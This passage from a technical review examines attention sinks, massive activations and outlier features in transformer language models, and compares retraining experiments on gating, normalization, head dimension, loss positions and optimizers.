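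Qiu and colleagues conclude that sinks do not require massive activations. They also write that the gate on values does not reduce attention to the first token, but their figures show a drop of more than a third. Ranking all seven models by attention to the first token gives the same order as ranking them by largest activation, although the two quantities vary by very different amounts across models. A model with full-strength sinks and no massive activations would be stronger evidence that the two are independent.

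### Whether removing sinks improved the model

The model with the best gate had the weakest sink and the lowest perplexity, but this doesn't show that sinks are harmful. The gate also adds parameters and a non-linear step to the attention layer, and either could have improved the model even if weakening the sink had no effect.

Qiu and colleagues enlarged the ungated model to test whether extra parameters could explain the gate's improvement. Adding 201 million parameters as extra query heads lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.953, and adding 400 million as extra experts lowered it to 5.964. The per-channel gate lowered it to 5.761 with 201 million added parameters, and the per-head gate lowered it to 5.792 with only 1.6 million. In parameter-matched dense models with 1.7 billion parameters, the gate lowered perplexity from 7.499 to 7.404 after 400 billion tokens and from 6.180 to 6.130 after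 3.5 trillion. Parameter count therefore can't explain the improvement, although the gain is smaller in the matched dense models.

Non-linearity is harder to rule out. In ordinary attention, no non-linear step separates the matrix $W_V$, which produces a head's values, from the matrix $W_O$, which processes their average. The two therefore act as the single matrix $W_VW_O$, and the small size of the head limits its rank. Adding a non-linear step between them lets the layer compute a wider range of functions. Applying RMSNorm to each head's output, which adds almost no parameters and no gate, lowered perplexity to 5.847, about two thirds of the best gate's gain. Qiu and colleagues give no sink measurements for that model. These would be useful because a head whose output always has the same length can't use a sink to make that output small.

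The gate restricted to factors between 0.5 and 1 left 45.1 percent of attention on the first token, yet it achieved nearly half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity. At least that part of the improvement therefore does not come from removing sinks.

Wang tried to isolate what a head gains from being able to output nothing. In one set of models, Wang added a learned constant for each head to the denominator of softmax, so that the weights on real tokens could sum to less than one. The constant works like Gu and colleagues' extra key with a value of zero, but with the same score for every token. It adds no gate and hardly any parameters. Wang trained each model with three seeds and compared runs with the same seed. The table shows, with standard errors, how much the constant lowered the loss and how much a gate on the values lowered it further.

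| Parameters | Gain from the constant | Further gain from the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.0185 ± 0.0033 | 0.0036 ± 0.0008 |
| 50 million | 0.0068 ± 0.0003 | 0.0065 ± 0.0016 |
| 124 million | 0.0052 ± 0.0025 | 0.0054 ± 0.0012 |
| 350 million | 0.0103 ± 0.0084 | 0.0089 ± 0.0027 |

Giving heads an explicit way to output nothing seems to help slightly, though the estimate for the largest model is too uncertain to be strong evidence. Even a clear benefit would not show that sinks do damage, because the constant absorbs surplus attention just as a sink does. Wang attributes the gate's further gain to filtering, which suppresses values that consist mostly of irrelevant features. But Qiu and colleagues' restricted gate can't switch a head off, and it can't filter individual values because it acts on the head's output after the averaging. It still lowered perplexity, so filtering and switching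 off can't fully explain why gates help, which suggests that non-linearity also contributes.

The comparison changes when the models process texts longer than those used in training. Qiu and colleagues trained their dense models further on texts of 32,000 tokens, then altered the positional encoding to handle 128,000. Before that alteration, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ungated model 79.5 on a long-text benchmark at 32,000 tokens, so the sinks appear not to have hurt performance within the training length. Afterwards, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the ungated model 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that sinks adapt poorly when the positional encoding changes without retraining, but they have no theory of why.

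The gate's stabilizing effect at high learning rates may come more from the smaller activations than from the missing sinks. At a learning rate of 0.008, the ungated 48-layer model ended with a perplexity of 9.195. Adding an extra normalization to each block's output lowered this to 7.407, close to the gated model's 7.325. In a separate set of retraining runs, this kind of normalization, called sandwich normalization, suppressed massive activations but left sinks in place.

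### Feed-forward blocks and normalization

Those runs come from Sun and colleagues, who first traced how a trained model produces a massive activation. In Llama 2 7B, each feed-forward block multiplies two linear functions of its input, a design called SwiGLU. In the few channels with massive activations, the output is approximately

$$\lambda\,(s^\top \tilde h)^2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalized input, $s$ is a direction shared by all these channels, and $\lambda$ is a large constant for each channel. RMSNorm gives $\tilde h$ a length of 64 in this model. An input that points exactly along $s$ produces $4096\lambda$, whereas one whose cosine with $s$ is 0.1 produces only $41\lambda$. The first token attends only to itself, so the attention blocks apply the same linear map to it whatever text follows, and this map turns it towards $s$. Across seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98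 percent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

This account might suggest that a model without SwiGLU would have no massive activations. Sun and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models with the Llama design from scratch, on 100 billion tokens each. They recorded each model's largest activation and its sink ratio, which is the share of heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average. The standard model's sink ratio was 46.0 percent. Its closeness to Qiu and colleagues' 46.7 percent is a coincidence, because their figure is a share of attention rather than of heads.

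| Changed part | Version | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | standard model | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3818 |
| Feed-forward | GeLU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3369 |
| Feed-forward | single linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Feed-forward | replaced by attention | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Normalization | sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalization | sandwich, with QKNorm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
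| Normalization | DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

GeLU, an older feed-forward design without the multiplication, produced massive activations almost as large at the same perplexity. Smaller ones built up gradually over many layers even in a model with no feed-forward blocks. Inspection had correctly identified how Llama 2 7B makes massive activations, but retraining showed that models can form them without that mechanism.

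Normalization had a much larger effect. Sandwich normalization applies RMSNorm to each block's output before the output is added to the residual stream. With 4,096 channels, RMSNorm can't produce a value above 64 before its learned scale is applied, so a single block can't easily add an extreme value. The largest activation fell to 520, and the sink ratio barely moved. In the QKNorm version, input normalization applies only to the queries and keys, and the largest activation was 92. Sun and colleagues infer that massive activations form mainly because of their effect on queries and keys.

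DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a bounded function that acts on each channel separately. A large value in one channel then can't shrink the others, so a massive activation no longer turns the token's vector into a near-constant one. The largest activation fell 25-fold, to 153, and the sink ratio rose to 61.0 percent. The first token still served as the sink, but not because of extreme values. Sun and colleagues report only the absolute size of the activations, so a change in the overall scale of the residual stream could account for part of the fall. But the sinks were stronger than in the standard model at nearly the same perplexity, so this is better evidence that sinks can form without massive activations than the result from Qiu and colleagues' gate on values.

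### Head dimension and gating

Sun and colleagues propose that a sink can form only if a head's vectors have enough dimensions to keep the sink token's key apart from all other keys. They tested this by varying the head dimension, the number of entries in each key. With 32 heads throughout, the sink ratio fell from 46.0 percent at a dimension of 128 to 4.1 percent at 8. Reducing the dimension also shrinks the attention layers, so they ran a second series that kept the number of heads times the head dimension at 4,096.

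| Heads | Head dimension | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 52.1% | 3429 | 10.1 |
| 32 | 128 | 46.0% | 3818 | 10.1 |
| 64 | 64 | 44.1% | 2523 | 10.2 |
| 128 | 32 | 41.1% | 1916 | 10.3 |
| 256 | 16 | 30.8% | 1750 | 10.4 |
| 512 | 8 | 11.0% | 1205 | 10.7 |

Larger heads have more sinks, as the geometric account predicts, but the models with few sinks also perform worse. Small heads may have too few dimensions to form a sink, or they may be worse at attention overall. The effect levels off at larger dimensions, which may be why Gu and colleagues found no steady trend when they varied the dimension from 96 to 768.

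The gating runs largely reproduce Qiu and colleagues' results in a dense model four times as large. A per-channel gate that depends on the current token's representation gave a sink ratio of 4.5 percent and a largest activation of 202. A per-head gate gave 6.4 percent and 186. Gates with learned but fixed factors left the sink ratio between 41 and 44 percent, as did a gate that depended only on the token's position. Perplexity was 10.1 for the standard model, 10.0 with the per-channel gate and 10.1 with the per-head gate. The model with GeLU also had a perplexity of 10.1, with a sink ratio of 69.3 percent. Removing nearly all the sinks therefore barely improved perplexity in these models, which is further reason not to credit sink removal for the gain in the mixture-of-experts model.

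One of the less effective gates applies a single factor to all heads, and another depends only on the current token's identity, not its context. Their sink ratios were almost identical, at 31.2 and 31.1 percent, but their largest activations were 316 and 1966, so the strength of the sinks evidently does not determine the size of the activations.

### Whether the separation runs in both directions

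DynamicTanh and QKNorm remove massive activations but leave sinks in place. The language models described earlier also suggest that sinks can occur without massive activations, since their training mask strengthened the sink while their vectors stayed small. In neuropsychology, a double dissociation is when one kind of injury impairs one ability and spares a second, and another kind does the reverse. The equivalent here would also require a change that removes sinks and leaves massive activations.

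The first half alone is compatible with a close causal link. Suppose that heads need sinks, and that massive activations are the easiest way to make them in a standard pre-norm model. Blocking massive activations would force the network to make sinks another way, as happened with DynamicTanh. Adding a gate would remove the need for sinks, and the massive activations would disappear too, as happened in both sets of gating runs. Only massive activations that persist without sinks would conflict with this account.

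One set of runs by Sun and colleagues appears to show this. They varied which positions in each text counted towards the loss. The standard model learned from predictions at all positions from 1 to 4,096, while other models learned only from predictions made after a long stretch of text.

| Positions that count towards the loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3818 |
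| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30634 |

In the third row, the sink ratio falls to 8.0 percent while the largest activation grows elevenfold, with no change in perplexity. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help some heads concentrate on nearby text by absorbing attention that would otherwise go to distant tokens. They see massive activations as having a separate role, acting as constants available throughout the network, which would explain why they can remain when the sinks mostly disappear.

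Sun and colleagues computed every sink ratio on texts of 64 tokens, but in the models with few sinks, no prediction before position 1,024 counted towards the loss. Training shaped those early tokens only through their usefulness to later ones, so how they distribute their attention may reveal little about how the heads behave at positions where predictions did count. Tokens beyond position 1,024 might still direct much of their attention to the first token, which a 64-token text can't show.

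Gu and colleagues also found massive activations without sinks in a model they did not retrain. When they fed Llama 2 7B one repeated token, the share of heads with a sink fell from 92.5 percent to zero. The repeated tokens have identical vectors, so all of them carry massive activations and none stands out. This shows that a massive activation attracts extra attention only if other tokens lack one, but it does not show that a network with no use for sinks would form massive activations.

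The first half of the double dissociation is therefore well supported, while the second depends on the runs with altered loss positions. Measuring attention from tokens beyond position 1,024 in those models would test the second half directly. A positive result still would not show whether ordinary text prediction requires sinks, because leaving out the early positions changes the task. The evidence on that question comes from the gated and sigmoid models, which were trained on the original task.

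## Whether transformers need the rescaling that sinks perform

Sun and colleagues conclude from their retraining runs that a language model can do without attention sinks, or without massive activations, with no measurable loss in performance. In January 2026, Qiu, Huang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team had drawn what looks like the opposite conclusion from similar experiments. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, they argue that extreme values let a transformer rescale its other values, and that this "outlier-driven rescaling" is essential for training. Several of them had also written the 2025 paper on gated attention, and they agree that a model with suitable gates relies much less on outliers. The two groups disagree about what happens when a model loses its outliers without gaining a gate.

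### How one large channel weakens the others

RMSNorm gives every vector the same length, so shrinking all of a token's channels doesn't weaken its signal to the next layer. Making one channel very large does weaken it, provided that RMSNorm then suppresses that channel with its learned weights.

Suppose a vector has four channels, with a learned weight of 0.006 for the first and 1 for the others. RMSNorm leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) at the same length, and the learned weights turn it into (0.006, 1, 1, 1). If the first channel rises to 10, the vector's length becomes 10.15, and RMSNorm turns it into (1.97, 0.197, 0.197, 0.197). After the learned weights are applied, the next layer receives (0.012, 0.197, 0.197, 0.197). The large channel has almost vanished, and its only lasting effect is to shrink the other three to about a fifth of their former size.

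Qiu and colleagues prove a general version. Let $r$ be the size of the outlier divided by the length of the whole vector, let $\lambda_{\max}$ be the largest learned weight, and let the outlier's own weight be at most $\epsilon\lambda_{\max}$. The root mean square of the output (its length divided by the square root of the number of channels) is then at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2r^2}$$

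In the example, $r$ rises from 0.5 to 0.985 and the bound falls from 0.87 to 0.17.

The proof shows that a network could control a vector's strength this way, and the learned weights of trained networks suggest that they do. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues found that channel 304 was unusually large for nearly all tokens, and that its learned weight fell as low as 0.004 while most weights stayed near 1. They call such a channel, also known as an outlier feature, a residual sink because, like an attention sink, it adds little itself and mainly shrinks everything else.

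### Suppressing outliers during training

If this rescaling matters, blocking it should harm training, and a gate should repair the harm. Qiu and colleagues tested this by training 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens each. They blocked outliers in several ways, with and without the 2025 paper's gate on each head's output. They adjusted the width of the feed-forward blocks to keep the parameter count constant.

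| Change | Loss, ordinary attention | Largest activation | Loss, gated attention | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.964 | 6,000 | 1.957 | 2,800 |
| Clipping at 1,000 | 1.970 | 1,000 | 1.958 | 1,000 |
| Clipping at 100 | diverged | – | – | – |
| Clipping at 10 | diverged | – | 1.960 | 10 |
| Sigmoid in feed-forward blocks | 1.975 | 1,300 | 1.955 | 800 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 2.216 | 73 | 2.041 | 32 |

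Clipping resets any value in the residual stream that exceeds a threshold to that threshold throughout training. With ordinary attention, a threshold of 100 or lower made training diverge early. A threshold of 1,000 caused frequent loss spikes and raised the final loss by 0.006. With gated attention, even a threshold of 10 raised the final loss by only 0.003. Qiu and colleagues infer that training becomes unstable mainly because the attention layers can no longer rescale, and that outlier features make a smaller contribution of their own.

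Small activations alone probably don't explain the divergence, because Sun and colleagues' model with sandwich normalization and QKNorm trained without trouble with a largest activation of 92. The two teams' models differ in width and learning rate, so that value may not be comparable between them. But a hard clip can also do damage in other ways, such as by blocking the gradient, since a clipped value normally passes none back. Sandwich normalization may also leave rescaling possible, because a block could produce a large channel internally, and the added RMSNorm would then shrink the other channels before the output reaches the residual stream. Measuring activations inside the blocks would show whether this happens.

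A gentler change is to replace swish with a sigmoid in SwiGLU feed-forward blocks. These blocks multiply two terms, one of which first passes through swish, an unbounded function. A sigmoid stays between 0 and 1, which makes extreme outputs harder to produce. The replacement raised the loss by 0.011 with ordinary attention but lowered it by 0.002 with gated attention. Suppressing outliers therefore increased the loss only in the model without a gate, as the rescaling hypothesis predicts. If the sigmoid were generally a worse choice, it should have raised the loss in both models.

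Many of the other differences are too small to be strong evidence. Qiu and colleagues report no variation across seeds, and Wang's paired comparisons of smaller models had standard errors of up to 0.008. Sun and colleagues round perplexity to one decimal place. Near a perplexity of 10, a change of 0.1 corresponds to a change in loss of 0.01, so most of the increases in loss that Qiu and colleagues attribute to clipping would not show up in Sun and colleagues' results. A report of no measurable increase is therefore compatible with an increase of 0.006.

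One comparison in the same set of runs counts against the view that attention needs softmax and its sinks. Qiu and colleagues also trained a model with linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of dividing a fixed total of weight among earlier tokens. Massive activations disappeared, with the largest activation at 510, although outlier features remained. The model's loss was 1.933, 0.031 lower than with ordinary attention. But the linear layers come from a design that has its own gates, so the model may have had another way to control the strength of its outputs.

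### The conflict over DynamicTanh

The large cost of DynamicTanh is harder to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' results, because they made the same replacement and found no cost at all. DynamicTanh computes

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)=\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$$

separately for each channel, with learned $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. If $\alpha=0.5$, $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, then (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.46, 0.46, 0.46, 0.46) and (10, 1, 1, 1) becomes (1.00, 0.46, 0.46, 0.46). The large channel leaves the others as they were, so this layer can't perform outlier-driven rescaling.

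| | Sun and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 2 billion |
| Channels in the residual stream | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Training tokens | 100 billion | 120 billion |
| Learning rate with RMSNorm | 0.0003 | 0.0043 |
| Learning rates tried with DynamicTanh | 0.0003 | 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 |
| Learning rate of the reported DynamicTanh model | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
| Result with RMSNorm | perplexity 10.1 | loss 1.964 |
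| Result with DynamicTanh | perplexity 10.0 | loss 2.216 |

Qiu and colleagues report a loss increase of 0.259, although the two losses they print differ by 0.252. (Using the gated model's loss, 1.957, would give 0.259.) Either increase is large. An increase of 0.252 raises perplexity by 29 percent, which in Sun and colleagues' experiment would have meant a perplexity of about 13 instead of 10.0.

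The difference in learning rates probably explains part of the conflict. In the smaller model, DynamicTanh converged only at 0.0005, so Qiu and colleagues compared it with an RMSNorm model trained at a rate more than eight times higher. They report no RMSNorm model trained at 0.0005. In Sun and colleagues' tests, lowering the rate eightfold, from its best value of 0.0006 to 0.000075, raised the perplexity of their RMSNorm model from 10.0 to 11.8, a difference in loss of 0.17. If the smaller model were equally sensitive, the learning rate would explain about two thirds of the gap.

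At 7 billion parameters, an architecture that trains only at low learning rates still performed as well as one that tolerates high rates. The best RMSNorm model in the learning-rate tests reached a perplexity of 10.0, and DynamicTanh matched it at a learning rate that nobody had tuned for it.

The learning-rate sweep in the smaller model also stops too soon. The best rate for DynamicTanh was the lowest one tried, so a lower rate, or one between 0.0005 and 0.001, might have worked better. Neither team states the starting value of $\alpha$, which can matter a great deal. If $\alpha$ is too large, tanh saturates near 1 or −1 and erases the differences between channels. If it is very small, the layer is almost linear and hardly limits large values. Jiachen Zhu and Yann LeCun, two of the four researchers on Sun and colleagues' paper, helped introduce DynamicTanh in 2025, so they may have known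 better than the other team how to set it up.

The evidence on the other side is also uncertain. Sun and colleagues state a training budget of 100 billion tokens, but their settings list 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, which is 10 billion. If the list is correct, they could have missed a disadvantage that appears late in training. The two DynamicTanh models may also have differed internally. Sinks persisted in Sun and colleagues' model, so its attention layers could still rescale their outputs. Qiu and colleagues classify their model as having no rescaling in attention, but they don't report measuring its sinks.

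The informative experiment that needs the least compute would be to train Qiu and colleagues' RMSNorm model at a learning rate of 0.0005. A loss near 2.2 would mean that DynamicTanh raises the loss only slightly at a matched rate and that its main weakness is instability at higher rates, while a loss near 1.96 would mean that the replacement itself raises the loss. A full answer would need RMSNorm and DynamicTanh tested in one codebase, at both model sizes, with several seeds, several starting values of $\alpha$ and a range of learning rates wide enough to include the best one for each.

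Adding gates to DynamicTanh reduced its loss from 2.216 to 2.041, and adding a second set after each DynamicTanh layer reduced it to 1.969. This is 0.005 above the original model and 0.018 above an RMSNorm model with gates in the same two places. Qiu and colleagues take the recovery as evidence that DynamicTanh had failed because it lacked rescaling. But the gated versions also trained at a learning rate of 0.002, four times that of the ungated version, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of rescaling from that of a higher learning rate.

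### Where the function goes when the outliers disappear

OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, released with open weights in 2025, have no attention sinks on real tokens. Their attention layers include a learned number $b$ in the denominator of softmax, as Wang's small models did:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{x_i}}{e^{b}+\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

If four tokens each have a score of 0 and $b=3$, their combined weight is only 0.17. The rest goes to the learned number $b$, which researchers call a learnable sink, and the head's output shrinks as it would with an ordinary sink.

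Qiu and colleagues also found no massive activations in GPT-OSS, although outlier features were still present. Qwen3-Next, a later Qwen model with gated attention, has weak attention sinks and a largest activation of only 38.5, but channel 1572 is still consistently larger than all the others across tokens. These released models differ from older ones in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of one change, but they do show that outlier features can exist without strong attention sinks. This makes sense if sinks work through the softmax in attention and outlier features work through RMSNorm, because adding a gate or a learnable sink to the attention layer doesn't provide a new way to rescale a vector through RMSNorm.

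To give RMSNorm one, Qiu and colleagues first added a learned vector $\lambda_1$ that multiplies the channels before normalization:

$$\mathrm{PreAffine}(x)=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\lambda_1\odot x)$$

In the four-channel example, let $\lambda_1$ be (10, 1, 1, 1). The input (1, 1, 1, 1) then produces the same output as (10, 1, 1, 1) did before. If the input's first channel falls to 0, the other three outputs are 1.15 instead of 0.197. A change of ordinary size in the residual stream therefore controls the strength of the whole vector.

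Adding this vector to the 2-billion-parameter model with gated attention reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 640 and the loss by 0.003. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, adding it left no channel persistently large. For channel 1326, the learned $\lambda_1$ reached 7.19, while the ordinary weight after normalization was only 0.06. So the model still amplified one channel, used it to shrink the others and then suppressed it, but the amplification now took place inside the normalization layer.

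The timing fits this explanation. Outliers surged in the first tenth of training and then faded. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the surge happened because the entries of $\lambda_1$ were not yet large enough to take over their role. Quantization also revealed the hidden outliers. Even with a standard correction for outliers, reducing weights and activations to 4 bits lowered the model's average benchmark score by 2.8 points, compared with 1.5 for the model without $\lambda_1$.

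The second modification, GatedNorm, changes the size of the outliers and not only their location. It multiplies each normalized vector by factors between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from the vector itself. In the 2-billion-parameter model, it adds 3.7 million parameters, about 0.2 percent of the total, and it reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951. The 24.6-billion-parameter model had no early surge of outliers, and its learned weight furthest from 1 was 0.73, so the model no longer had to suppress a channel it had just made large. GatedNorm raised that model's average benchmark score from 52.7 to 54.8, and quantization lowered the new score by only 1.2 points.

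A variant of the gate with one factor for the whole vector isolates the rescaling, because it can only strengthen or weaken all channels together. It reduced the outlier features about as much as the per-channel gate did, which is good evidence that their function was rescaling. But the model with this variant performed about as well as the model without a gate, so removing outliers can't account for most of the improvement from the per-channel gate.

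| What the network weakens | With outliers | With learned parameters | With a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A head's output | sink on a token | learnable sink | gate on the head's output |
| A normalized vector | outlier feature | learned vector before RMSNorm | gate after RMSNorm |

All the designs in the table can perform the same functions, so retraining with one of them shows that a transformer doesn't need outliers, but not whether it needs rescaling. To test that, an experiment would have to block every way of rescaling. The 2025 model with RMSNorm on each head's output came close to this, and it predicted better than the standard one. But its heads could still rescale their outputs by attending to a token whose value points in a direction that the next matrix maps to zero. After normalization, that component would shrink the others, just as a large channel does. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge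 that they haven't explained why training would need rescaling.

### A task for which softmax attention needs a sink

A proof can cover all networks of a given kind, whereas retraining can test only some of them. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) gives such a proof for a task that requires a head to switch on and off.

Each input is a sequence of at least four tokens. One entry in a token's vector marks the first token, another marks a single trigger token, and a third marks all the rest. The remaining entries hold random content, except in the first token, where they are zero. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens from the second through the trigger. Everywhere else it must output zero. For example, if the second, third and fourth tokens contain 4, 2 and 7 and the third is the trigger, the correct outputs for that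 content are 0, 0, 3 and 0.

The main theorem concerns a single layer of softmax attention. Let $\alpha_{i,1}$ be the weight that position $i$ gives to the first token. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta$ such that every model whose worst error is at most $\eta$ has, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\alpha_{i,1}\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

at every position $i$ other than the trigger. In other words, the closer the model comes to solving the task, the closer its sink must come to taking all the attention.

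Ran-Milo argues by contradiction, supposing that a nearly perfect model gives ordinary tokens a substantial share of the weight at positions where the output must be zero. The matrix that produces values must then map many of those tokens almost to zero. Two of these tokens can have nearly identical values even though their content differs clearly in one entry. If each in turn precedes the same trigger, the correct averages differ, but the model has nearly identical values from which to compute them. The trigger's own value can't correct for this, because it can only move the output along one fixed direction. The model therefore gets at least one average wrong. The first token's value, however, can be zero without any loss of information, because the average leaves that token out.

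For models with several layers, the theorem shows only that at least one layer must have a near-total sink at some position that is neither the first nor the trigger. It doesn't identify the layer. The proof covers stacks of attention layers without feed-forward blocks or residual connections. In experiments with sequences of 16 tokens, Ran-Milo added residual connections and several heads per layer. Sinks still formed, although one head in a four-layer model had none.

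ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one, solves the task without a sink. Ran-Milo proves this by construction. If $x^{(i)}_2$ is the entry that marks the trigger and $x^{(k)}_3$ the entry that marks an ordinary token, one suitable score is

$$s_{ik}=x^{(i)}_2\left(x^{(k)}_2+x^{(k)}_3\right)$$

The score is 1 if position $i$ is the trigger and token $k$ is not the first, and 0 otherwise. Dividing the scores by $i-1$, the number of tokens after the first, gives exactly the weights of the required average. At non-trigger positions, all weights are zero, so the output is zero. Trained ReLU models also reached low error with almost no attention on the first token.

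The theorem therefore shows that sinks are necessary given a particular attention function. It also covers other functions whose weights always add up to at least some positive constant, provided that adding a token never increases the weight of an existing one. Gu and colleagues' sigmoid model with weights that sum to one meets these conditions and formed sinks, while their unnormalized version does not and had almost none. The theorem also does not cover attention with a learnable sink, which lets the combined weight of the real tokens approach zero, or with a gate, which can make the output zero whatever the weights are.

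The proof's implications for language models depend on whether predicting text requires heads of this kind. Ran-Milo cites earlier case studies that found such heads, including one in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. But the task in the proof requires an output of zero by definition. In a real network, a later layer might cancel or ignore an unwanted output, and nobody has proved that accurate text prediction rules this out.

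### Long contexts and newer attention designs

The gate that removes sinks is now part of deployed models, and researchers have begun to examine how it replaces them. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, analysed a gated Qwen model with about a billion parameters. When many tokens attend to the same sink, their outputs share a pattern. Kim and colleagues compared the outputs before and after the gate and found that it left less than 5 percent of the original energy, both in directions closely aligned with sinks and in the others. After they removed differences in overall scale, the sink-aligned directions kept 74 percent of their variation and the others kept 94.5 percent. The gate therefore mostly shrinks outputs overall, and it weakens the sink pattern somewhat more than the rest. Before the gate, the strongest pattern was still often aligned with a sink,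 so gated training had not removed every trace of sinks from this model.

The gate also reduces the gradient that reaches the first token's value. Kim and colleagues connect this to a proposal that massive activations form in response to concentrated gradients at the sink. If that proposal is right, rescaling may matter for learning as well as for the trained network's output. Their analysis doesn't test whether training fails when a model can't reduce those gradients.

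The evidence has a larger gap for long texts. The gated-attention experiments of 2025 stopped at 128,000 tokens, and *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that nobody has published measurements of sinks at one million. Kimi K3, a 2026 language model with 2.8 trillion parameters, has an advertised context of that length. It uses gated softmax attention in only 24 of its 93 layers and linear attention in the other 69.

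Their own experiments are far too small to fill the gap. They trained models with about a million parameters on sequences of 96 tokens and tested them on up to 768. A gate lowered the average attention on the first token from 31.6 to 26.1 percent, but three ordinary models that differed only in their seeds ranged from 8.9 to 45.5 percent. The gate had also barely learned to close, with an average factor of 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the much larger gated model of 2025. The models that imitated Kimi K3's mixture of layers never learned the retrieval task, so they provide no evidence about whether such a mixture can work without sinks.

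Changing the loss had a clearer effect. When Rizwan and colleagues scored only the final answer instead of every prediction, attention on the first token fell from 31.6 to 4.9 percent, and accuracy on the answer hardly changed (32.0 and 33.3 percent). This fits the idea that sinks form where heads have nothing useful to add but their output still affects the loss. The support is weak because neither model had learned the task well. Returning any of the four candidate answers in the text would score 25 percent.

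The same experiments show that a fixed threshold for sinks can mislead when texts get longer. In the ordinary models, the first token's share of attention fell from 31.6 percent at 96 tokens to 12.6 percent at 768, but it rose from about 30 times to about 97 times what an even division would give. In Kimi K3, averaging over layers could also mislead. Linear layers have no softmax weights and therefore no sinks in the usual sense, so counting them as layers without a sink would make the average low even if the 24 softmax layers had strong sinks.

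## Outlier features under different optimizers

Gates and new normalization layers change what a network can compute, so a structure may disappear because a new component now performs its function. Changing only the optimizer avoids this problem because the network can still represent exactly the same functions, though training takes a different path to one of them. Outlier features, which are channels whose activations are far larger than the others at nearly all tokens, are a good structure to test this way because there is a simple argument that no single channel should be special.

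### Why individual channels should not matter

Every layer reads from the residual stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. Rotating all the vectors in the stream in the same way, and adjusting the matrices to compensate, leaves the network's outputs unchanged but makes each channel a mixture of all the old ones. Since the computation doesn't favour any set of axes, one would expect training to spread a strong feature over many channels. But outlier features show that the residual stream does have a set of axes with a special role, called a "privileged basis". Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for its cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*.

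Their model had 200 million parameters and 1,280 channels. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 channels exceeded 6 in absolute value for at least one token. LayerNorm was a possible cause, because it learns a separate scale for each channel. They retrained the model with a normalization that has a single scale and doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The retrained model performed just as well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

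Another possible cause of the outliers was rounding in floating-point arithmetic, which might favour keeping large and small features in different channels. To test this, the researchers trained two models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. One model used a single rotation for all layers, and the other used a separate rotation for every read and write. Both performed like the original, and neither had outliers in its residual stream. But after the rotation was undone, in the coordinates the layers use for their calculations, the shared-rotation model had outliers about as extreme as the original's. The model with separate rotations had only slight traces of them there.

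A transformer therefore doesn't need outliers in particular channels of its residual stream. But their disappearance from those channels doesn't show that the model has no outliers. In the shared-rotation model, they had only moved to the axes of the weight matrices, which are also the axes that the Adam optimizer works with. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the outliers to Adam, but they did not retrain with another optimizer.

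### How optimizers treat the axes

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter: $m$, the average of its gradient, and $v$, the average of its squared gradient. It then changes the parameter $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ gives every parameter its own step size, so parameters with small gradients move about as fast as those with large ones.

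At the first step, $m/\sqrt{v}$ is the sign of the gradient (after Adam's standard correction for starting both averages at zero). If the gradient for two parameters is (3, 4), Adam steps along (1, 1), ignoring the minus sign. Now rotate the axes so that the same gradient lies along the first one and becomes (5, 0). Adam steps along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original axes. Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes, even though the slope is the same. Plain gradient descent (SGD) steps along the gradient in both cases.

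Muon, an optimizer introduced in 2024, treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole. It averages the gradient over recent steps to get a matrix $G$, which can be written as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are rotations (possibly with a reflection) and $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix of strengths. Muon then replaces $G$ with approximately $UV^\top$, which makes all the strengths equal. If a rotation $Q$ of the axes turns $G$ into $QG=(QU)\Sigma V^\top$, Muon's step becomes $QUV^\top$. This is the original step rotated by $Q$, so the choice of axes makes no difference.

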